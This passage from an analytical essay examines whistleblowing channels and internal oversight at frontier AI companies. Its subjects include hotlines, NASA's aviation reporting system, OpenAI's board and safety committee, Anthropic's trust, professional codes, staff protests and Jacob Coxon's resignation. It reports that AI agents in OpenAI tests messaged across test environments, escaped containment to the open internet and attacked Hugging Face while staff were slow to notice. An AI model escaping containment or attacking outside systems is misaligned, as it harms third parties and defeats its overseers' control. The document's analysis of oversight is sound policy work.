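It is hard to tell how much AIWI's campaign achieved. AIWI sent OpenAI a critique of its old policy, and the new policy at least partly addresses eight of the critique's 13 recommendations, but OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. AIWI credits Anthropic with publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, because SB 53 took effect two weeks later. The law doesn't require publication, but it gave both companies a reason to rewrite their procedures. Another company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the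 campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI's decision to publish its policy let outsiders find the gaps between it and SB 53. But outsiders can't tell from a policy whether the channel works, so AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the number of retaliation complaints. No AI company does so regularly, though Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and has informally given METR some information on its use. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their cases.

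### Whether hotlines prevent lawsuits

The best-known evidence that internal channels help comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. The paper uses records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, obtained from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies.

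Companies with more internal reports faced fewer government fines and significant lawsuits, and these cost them less. In a 2018 summary of early results, Stubben and Welch reported that a company whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

Hotlines could cause the correlation between more reports and fewer lawsuits by letting managers fix problems before anyone sues. But the number of reports depends both on how much goes wrong and on how willing staff are to speak. Suppose one company has 100 problems a year and its staff report 10% of them, which makes 10 reports. A better-run company has 40 problems and its staff report half, which makes 20. The second company has twice as many reports and far fewer problems that could end in court, so the correlation would appear even if neither company read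 its reports.

Stubben and Welch adjusted for measurable differences between companies, such as size, but honest management is hard to measure. A stronger test would need a law that forced some companies to improve their channels and exempted similar companies. SB 53 covers too few companies for such a test.

The same problem would affect any counts of internal reports that AI companies published. A low count, like an absence of complaints to a regulator, could mean either that employees are afraid to report problems or that the company is operating safely.

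### Aviation's neutral recipient

American pilots can report safety problems to a body that is neither their employer nor their regulator. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

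The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip.
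2. Analysts read the report and may telephone the person with questions.
3. NASA sends the strip back with a date stamp, which the reporter can keep as proof of filing.
4. NASA removes identifying details and can add the report to a public database. If it describes a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

In return, the FAA waives any fine or licence suspension for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days and has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence. The FAA can still record the violation.

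NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Many of the resulting changes are small, such as correcting a misleading chart, making runway markings clearer or renaming a navigation point that sounded like another one nearby. Researchers have also used the reports to study fatigue and misunderstandings between pilots and controllers. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft and training also contributed, and nobody can say exactly how much the reports contributed.

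NASA can't force anyone to act on the reports it receives. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, several American pilots used NASA's reporting system to complain about the aircraft, including its inadequate manuals. Some of their complaints concerned different faults from the one that caused the crash. The model stayed in service until a second one crashed in March 2019.

### Whether AI companies could copy it

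AI companies meet one condition for a near-miss reporting system, because the test escapes of 2026 gave them plenty to report. One company's account of a containment failure could help another avoid a similar failure, as United's warning could have helped TWA.

AI companies have less reason to share reports of hazards than pilots and airlines do. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die from it, and airlines gain little by hiding a confusing chart from competitors. An AI company, however, might reveal a valuable training method by explaining how a model escaped. AI reports would also be harder to anonymize than the aviation reports NASA handles. American controllers handle about 45,000 flights a day, so removing a name and a flight number hides a pilot well. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a rival could often guess which one had built the model.

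The largest gap is immunity. The United States has no AI regulator in the FAA's position, and AI engineers don't hold licences for one to suspend. They mainly fear their employer. An AI version would therefore need companies to promise not to punish staff who report honest mistakes. It might also need a state to reduce a company's fine if the company promptly reports its own accidental breach. California's attorney general could consider that under SB 53, but leniency for deliberate concealment would defeat the law's purpose.

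Even with immunity, a reporting database suits accidents better than deliberate decisions. If an engineer misconfigured the test environment, every company could learn what to check from a report without names. If executives knew about the flaw and chose to run the test, the engineer needs someone with the authority to overrule them, which the database doesn't provide.

AIWI already runs a small service, Third Opinion, through which insiders can anonymously put questions to independent experts without disclosing confidential information. An engineer could ask whether a certain kind of network connection makes a test environment unsafe, then use the answer to strengthen a report or drop a mistaken one. The service doesn't collect near misses from different companies or send out alerts. A neutral body could do both, beginning with containment failures, since companies have already disclosed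 some of these.

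## Boards, trusts and safety committees

If executives knowingly run a dangerous test, the people inside the company who can overrule them are its directors and whoever elects the directors. Shareholders usually elect the board, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this. A charity controls OpenAI and has a committee that can block releases. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the company's board.

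Overseers like these need three things to restrain management:

1. Information that does not pass through management. If they hear about a failed safety test only from the executives who want to launch the model, they may hear late or get a flattering version.
2. Power to stop a release or remove executives.
3. The ability to survive using that power. If directors lose their seats for overruling the chief executive, their successors will be slower to try.

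### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity with a commercial subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. A review by the law firm WilmerHale later found that they had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the review also found that a breakdown in trust, not worries about AI safety, had prompted the decision.

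The directors clearly had the power to remove Altman, but they had limited information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Much of what directors knew about Altman came from people who worked under him. One was Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

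The board's decision to remove Altman failed because employees had money at stake and an offer of jobs elsewhere. Investors were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and then anyone who wanted to follow him, at matching pay. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

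Threatening to resign would normally put an employee's salary at risk, but Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee holds $1 million in shares that will be worth little if the sale fails, and that Altman's return would raise the chance of a sale from 40% to 90%. His return is then worth about $500,000 to the employee. Each new signature also made staying behind riskier, since shares in a company without staff are worth very little. Many employees probably also admired Altman or thought the board had blundered, and the directors' brief explanation gave them little reason to think otherwise.

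OpenAI's directors reinstated Sam Altman within five days of removing him, although nobody had outvoted them or taken them to court. They could have let the staff leave, but they would then have controlled an almost empty company while Microsoft employed the same researchers without a charity overseeing them. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have given in. Three of the four directors who had removed Altman left the board.

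### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh both shareholders' interests and a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and still controls the company.

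The two attorneys general agreed not to object on certain conditions. The main ones appear in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
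- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The chair receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information they get.
- Within a year, a second foundation director also had to be someone who did not sit on the company's board.

The committee is more independent than it once was. Altman was a member when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in 2024, according to OpenAI's announcement at the time. Kolter now chairs the committee, and Altman is no longer on it. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment met the condition about a second director, roughly a month before the deadline.

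The committee has also used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The testimony weakens the objection that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen made to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the charity's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI has not explained when the delays happened or why. If each lasted only a few days, executives had little reason to resist, and the committee has yet to show that it could withstand serious opposition.

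### What the committee could have known about the Hugging Face attack

The committee's access to information looks much weaker than its formal power. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages, but did not see why this mattered. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about any of the earlier warnings.

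Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see would not have helped if nobody had told the directors. Even honest executives can't pass on a warning they haven't understood. The committee needs its own people who can read test logs and question engineers, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff.

If the committee has no investigators, that is at least partly the foundation's choice. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the foundation the staff it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

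The attack also exposed a possible gap in the committee's power. It happened during testing, but the committee's clearest power under the memorandum is over releases. The committee's remit also covers development, so its right of approval may extend to dangerous tests. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle whether it does.

### Whether the committee could survive a serious dispute

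A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A committee that blocked an important product would depend on the support of people who also help run the company that wants to sell it. These directors must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

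The attorneys general give the committee some protection that the 2023 board lacked. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's consent, and either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to changes that would materially weaken its control, and the state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review them. But the notice requirement does not itself let the state block those changes, and the state might agree to loosen the terms. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask for looser terms if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

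The California Attorney General has since sued over the Hugging Face attack, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the foundation and the company as defendants. The threat of liability may give the foundation's directors a reason to supervise more closely. But no court could make several hundred researchers stay if they decided to follow a dismissed chief executive to a competitor.

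### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's structure is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees choose four of the company's seven directors through a special share, Class T.

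The company's October 2026 filing to go public added a second centre of control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Unless most of the founders agree how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

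Ordinary investors therefore can't force the board to put profit first, which removes one source of pressure on a cautious board. The trust and the founders matter far more. The trust had a majority on paper, but a director it had appointed resigned in May 2026, and it had not filled the seat by 7 October, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive normally breaks ties, so Amodei could have decided a dispute over a release if the board had split along these lines. He would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own removal, but a tied motion would have failed anyway.

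Even with all four of its directors in place, the trust can stop a release only indirectly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. According to loops, the company's charter requires it to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model; loops inferred that the trust would then act through its directors to block them. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to decide whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model. The trustees could replace directors who refused to intervene, but a launch could easily happen first.

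### How shareholders can change the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The failsafe has a sensible purpose, since trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or pursue some private cause. Without it, nobody could remove them from control of a company that expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

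But the failsafe also limits how far the trustees can defy the people they oversee. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The founders might not need much help to change the trust, judging by their shareholdings. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders each have about 240 million ordinary shares, or 1.68 billion in total. The company's charitable fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 16.9 billion. The founders therefore hold at least 10% of the ordinary voting shares. These carry about 5% of the total vote, which raises the founders' share of it from 50.1% to about 55%.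 If, for illustration, changing the trust took two-thirds of all votes and the Class F share counted, the founders would need about 12 more percentage points, or roughly a quarter of the votes they didn't already hold.

In 2023 OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse a decision by its board, whereas Anthropic's employees could help overrule the trust by voting, without giving up their jobs. If the trust and the founders disagree, the trust is safest from being overruled when employees side with it. Employees' views therefore matter a great deal, even in a structure designed to keep power away from shareholders.

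| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI's safety committee in 2026 | Anthropic's trust in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Depended heavily on Altman and people under him | Whatever the company's directors receive; no known staff of its own | Advance notice of some actions |
| Power | Could remove the chief executive | Can halt releases | Elects four of seven directors; no clear direct veto over releases |
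| Survival | Three of the four who acted left | No pushback against two formal delays; no known major dispute | No known dispute; founders and employees can overrule it |

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to trade safety against profit, because they must balance the two, whereas OpenAI's must ignore profit on safety matters. Experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought this left Anthropic wide leeway to judge its own success. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for getting the balance wrong, so members of the public could not sue Anthropic for choosing profit over safety.

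### Who decides on a release

Boards rarely make the first decision about a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the Safety and Security Committee can intervene. Anthropic's 2024 framework gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board and the trust before going ahead. In both cases an executive with a commercial interest in the launch makes the decision, and overseers who disagree have to object.

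The advisory group's role may also be easy for OpenAI to change. In May 2026 the company published a narrower framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, this document omits the group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI can face a penalty under SB 53 for breaking the narrower framework, but bypassing the advisory group would probably break only a voluntary policy.

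The clearest public case of a delayed release came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traced the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. It is unclear whether the committee, the advisory group or Altman made the decision. The case is good evidence that staff warnings can stop a launch, but little evidence that the formal overseers can. Neither Anthropic's trust nor its board is publicly known to have stopped a release.

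### Chosen and informed by the people they oversee

The best argument for internal overseers is that they can act before a regulator knows there is anything to investigate. They can look at an unreleased model without exposing trade secrets, and Kolter's committee has delayed launches by asking for more data. They can also have the expertise that agencies struggle to hire. Kolter and Christiano could follow a technical dispute about a failed test, but Anthropic's trustees come from other fields. They are a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". They may be very good at telling whether a chief executive is honest, but they would need technical help to evaluate a model.

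Critics object that the people being supervised choose their supervisors and control what those supervisors learn. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier said could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called it "a gamble of sorts" to rely on the character of five people for such important decisions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the board committee that handles nominations, under an exemption from the usual stock exchange rules. At OpenAI, the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

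Somebody has to choose the overseers, and founders who worry about safety may choose well. Their choices are harder to trust when the overseers also depend on management for information, because outsiders can't tell whether a committee is satisfied or just uninformed. That dependence is easier to fix than the way overseers are chosen. OpenAI's Compliance team currently decides whether an employee's safety concern reaches the committee, and the researchers whom the company dismissed in 2026 wrote to its oversight bodies themselves. A direct channel to Kolter, and two or three full-time investigators to check the reports, would cost OpenAI very little. The engineer worried about a test two weeks away could then reach someone with the power to question it, without first persuading the managers who had approved it.

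## Professional norms, public warnings and collective action by staff

An engineer who can't find anyone willing to stop a dangerous test can still refuse to run it. One refusal rarely achieves much unless the next person refuses too, because a manager can give the work to somebody else. Older professions have found ways to make it more likely that the next person will refuse.

### How a profession restrains an employer

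In the United States, the plans for a bridge usually need the seal of a licensed engineer. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If a manager overrules an engineer and endangers lives, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. State boards enforce similar rules and can take away a licence. An engineer who seals a bad design therefore risks losing both their current job and the right to do any future work that needs a seal.

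The manager needs only one willing engineer, though. Suppose ten people could approve a design, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the manager will probably get a signature. If each has a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse rises to about 90%. Almost everyone has to follow a norm before it restrains an employer, and the threat of losing a licence can help by deterring engineers who would otherwise sign.

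Doctors have shown that refusing on professional grounds can work even against a state. The American Medical Association's code forbids them to take part in executions. In February 2006 two anaesthesiologists withdrew from the execution of Michael Morales in California, and the state postponed it because it could not find a replacement on the terms a judge had set. California has not executed anyone since, although lawsuits and a later moratorium also contributed. Other states have kept finding willing doctors.

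American lawyers have a more detailed duty. After the Enron scandal, the SEC required lawyers who handle a company's securities work to report evidence of serious lawbreaking up the company:

1. The lawyer tells the chief legal officer, who must look into it.
2. If the company does not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.
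3. In some cases the lawyer may then tell the SEC, but does not have to.

The SEC also proposed requiring lawyers to resign and notify the agency if the board ignored them. The legal profession objected, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. It has rarely punished anyone under the rule it did adopt.

The rule covers companies that have filed to sell shares to the public, so lawyers who work on Anthropic's securities filings have had this duty at least since the company's October filing. A lawyer who found that the company had misled investors about a failed safety test would have to report it, but the researcher who ran the test would have no comparable duty.

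### A code without a licence

AI researchers have a professional code from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists. Under the current version, adopted in 2018, members must report signs of risks that might cause harm, and whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing. But the ACM's worst penalty is expulsion, and a researcher doesn't need to be a member to work at an AI company.

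The ACM's code of ethics may have little effect on decisions, even among people who have read it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 168 students and professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their answers. Hypothetical dilemmas are a weak test of behavior at work, but a useful code should probably affect at least the answers to them.

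Only 81 people took the US licensing exam for software engineers between 2013 and 2018, and the organisers then dropped it. The ACM had opposed licensing years earlier, partly because the field lacked an agreed body of knowledge that could guarantee safe software. This objection is stronger for frontier AI, since no exam can test whether someone knows how to contain a model while the leading experts are still working that out.

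However, a licence also gives a named person a duty, and lawmakers could impose such a duty without requiring an exam. They could require someone to sign a statement that the test environment is secure before a dangerous test begins, and bar anyone who knowingly signs a false statement from signing again at any company. An engineer pressured to sign a false statement could then tell their manager that doing so would end their career.

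### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

People with a formal duty to the public can still fail to meet it if their employer controls them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them.

The two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, software that could push the aircraft's nose down acted on a false reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012. Boeing's analysis treated such a delay as potentially catastrophic. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew of the result, but the committee found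 no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Most of Boeing's engineers would not have had the protection of a state engineering licence, because many states exempt manufacturers' employees from needing one.

Congress changed the system in 2020. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing chooses, and supervisors who interfere with them can be fined. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, particularly over pay and the order of layoffs.

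AI companies rely on a similar arrangement with less legal backing. Their own staff judge whether a model is safe, and no agency appoints those staff or protects them from their managers. A licence or a duty to report would help only if someone outside the company could also protect the employee's job.

### Exit, voice and bargaining power

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an unhappy member of an organisation can leave ("exit") or try to change things by complaining ("voice"). Managers listen more carefully to people who could easily leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most may leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

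Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully escape a public harm by leaving the organization responsible. Parents who move their child out of a failing school still live in a community that the school serves badly. Similarly, a researcher who resigns because AI might kill everyone is in as much danger after leaving, so they still have a reason to speak out.

Resigning can even intensify the race between AI companies, which Coxon later condemned. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

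AI researchers have unusual power because their skills are scarce. Recruiters have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which drew on an Axios report. Researchers can also get favourable terms for their shares and considerable freedom to speak in public. California law adds to their power by voiding most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

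Most employees are easier to replace than these stars, and unvested shares give them a reason to stay quiet. Acting together reduces each person's risk of dismissal. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss at most 20 researchers over a dispute. If ten people sign a protest letter, all of them could lose their jobs, but if 500 sign, at most 4% of them would. The first few signatories take the greatest risk, so organisers can collect names privately and publish nothing until they have enough.

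AI may weaken the power staff have when they can stop work together. For example, if 30% of a company's research staff stopped work, output would fall by about 30% where people do all the research, but by only 6% where AI systems do 80% of it and keep running. The fall could be much larger if the strikers directed the AI systems, and a handful of them might then have more leverage than before. But a company that can automate its research will need the goodwill of fewer people over time, so staff who want lasting safeguards have a reason to ask for them soon.

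### Project Maven and its reversal

The best-known staff protest over AI began at Google in 2018. Google had agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be "in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

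The signatories made up only about 5% of the workforce. They won partly because the contract was small. Executives put its value at $9 million, although leaked emails suggested the work could grow much larger. The Pentagon found other contractors, so the protest affected Google's actions more than the military's.

Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The pledge was company policy, and nobody outside Google could enforce it. Management had also become less tolerant of staff protest by then. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people over sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to the organisers.

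Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, later tried to stop another Pentagon deal from inside. He gave the company's head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposals for what the contract should allow and how to oversee the work. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) describes testimony that the company signed before its senior policy staff had finished their review. Turner left and published an essay about it in July 2026.

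### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He was also leaving the AI industry, so no competitor gained from his exit.

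According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as alignment researcher Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of readers was probably much smaller.

Coxon's colleagues made the warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that this could happen in the next few years.

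One resignation is weak evidence of what a company's staff believe. If a company has 5,000 employees and only 1% of them expect a catastrophe, 50 people might still resign with a dramatic statement. Public agreement from a senior colleague who still works there is better evidence, although people who agree are more likely to reply than those who disagree. An anonymous survey of all staff would be better still.

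Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Within days Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But Amodei also published a plan to keep building. paddo concluded that the disagreement had never been about the facts, which seems mostly right. Exposure works best when a company is hiding what it does or would be ashamed of it. Coxon accused companies of taking a risk that their leaders openly admitted, and each leader could say that stopping alone would only help a rival.

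### Congress responds, then stalls

Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and those reacting included lawmakers who do not often speak forcefully about AI, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Within three days dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Axios, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee.

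House Republican leaders showed no such urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres.

The Senate seemed more promising. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was working with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so Coxon did not prompt the effort.

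On 10 September, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were divided over how far it should go. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were still debating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

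By 16 September the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's posts, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and reports that the committee would not take up a bill before the election.

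Public alarm made it more embarrassing for senators to do nothing, but it did not help them agree on whether to override state laws or how much power to give the commerce secretary. Senators needed time to bargain over those disputes, and the election left them little.

The warning may have had a slower effect. The three frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December are separate from the Cruz–Klobuchar draft, and one of them, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. None of them would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Coxon probably contributed to that shift, as did the summer's break-ins by AI agents and an election that will give Democrats control of Congress. Nobody can confidently separate these influences.

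### General warnings and specific disclosures

Coxon's posts were mainly a warning about general risk, which is different from an employee's disclosure that a particular test failed on a particular day. The New York City Council heard both kinds of statement on 5 October. Coxon testified voluntarily and in person, while Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit papers, testified remotely under subpoena.

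| Testimony | Kind of statement | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path | Forecast | Compare it with other forecasts |
| Coxon: AI writes most of the companies' code, and staff no longer check it very carefully | Broad factual claim | Ask each company for its rules and records on code review |
| Kokotajlo: OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the open internet | Specific event | Ask for logs and messages from those days |
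| Turner: Google signed a Pentagon deal before policy staff had finished reviewing his proposed terms | Specific event | Ask for the documents and compare dates |

A general warning can reach millions of people, put a subject on the agenda and encourage other insiders to speak. But it gives investigators little to work with, because it doesn't identify a document to request or a rule that someone may have broken. A specific disclosure can start an investigation even if only one official hears it. Others can also test its claims, though this means the speaker risks being proved wrong.

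Confidentiality agreements lead people to give only general warnings, so the public hears many opinions about danger but few of the facts behind them. This happened with the 2024 Right to Warn letter.

The specific claims at the hearing were not new. Turner had already described the Pentagon deal in his July essay, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years before the attack on Hugging Face. But a hearing can still prompt new disclosures. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that before this one began, the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially".

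Unlike someone posting on X, the Council could also pressure companies with subpoenas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceXAI stayed away despite receiving a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court.

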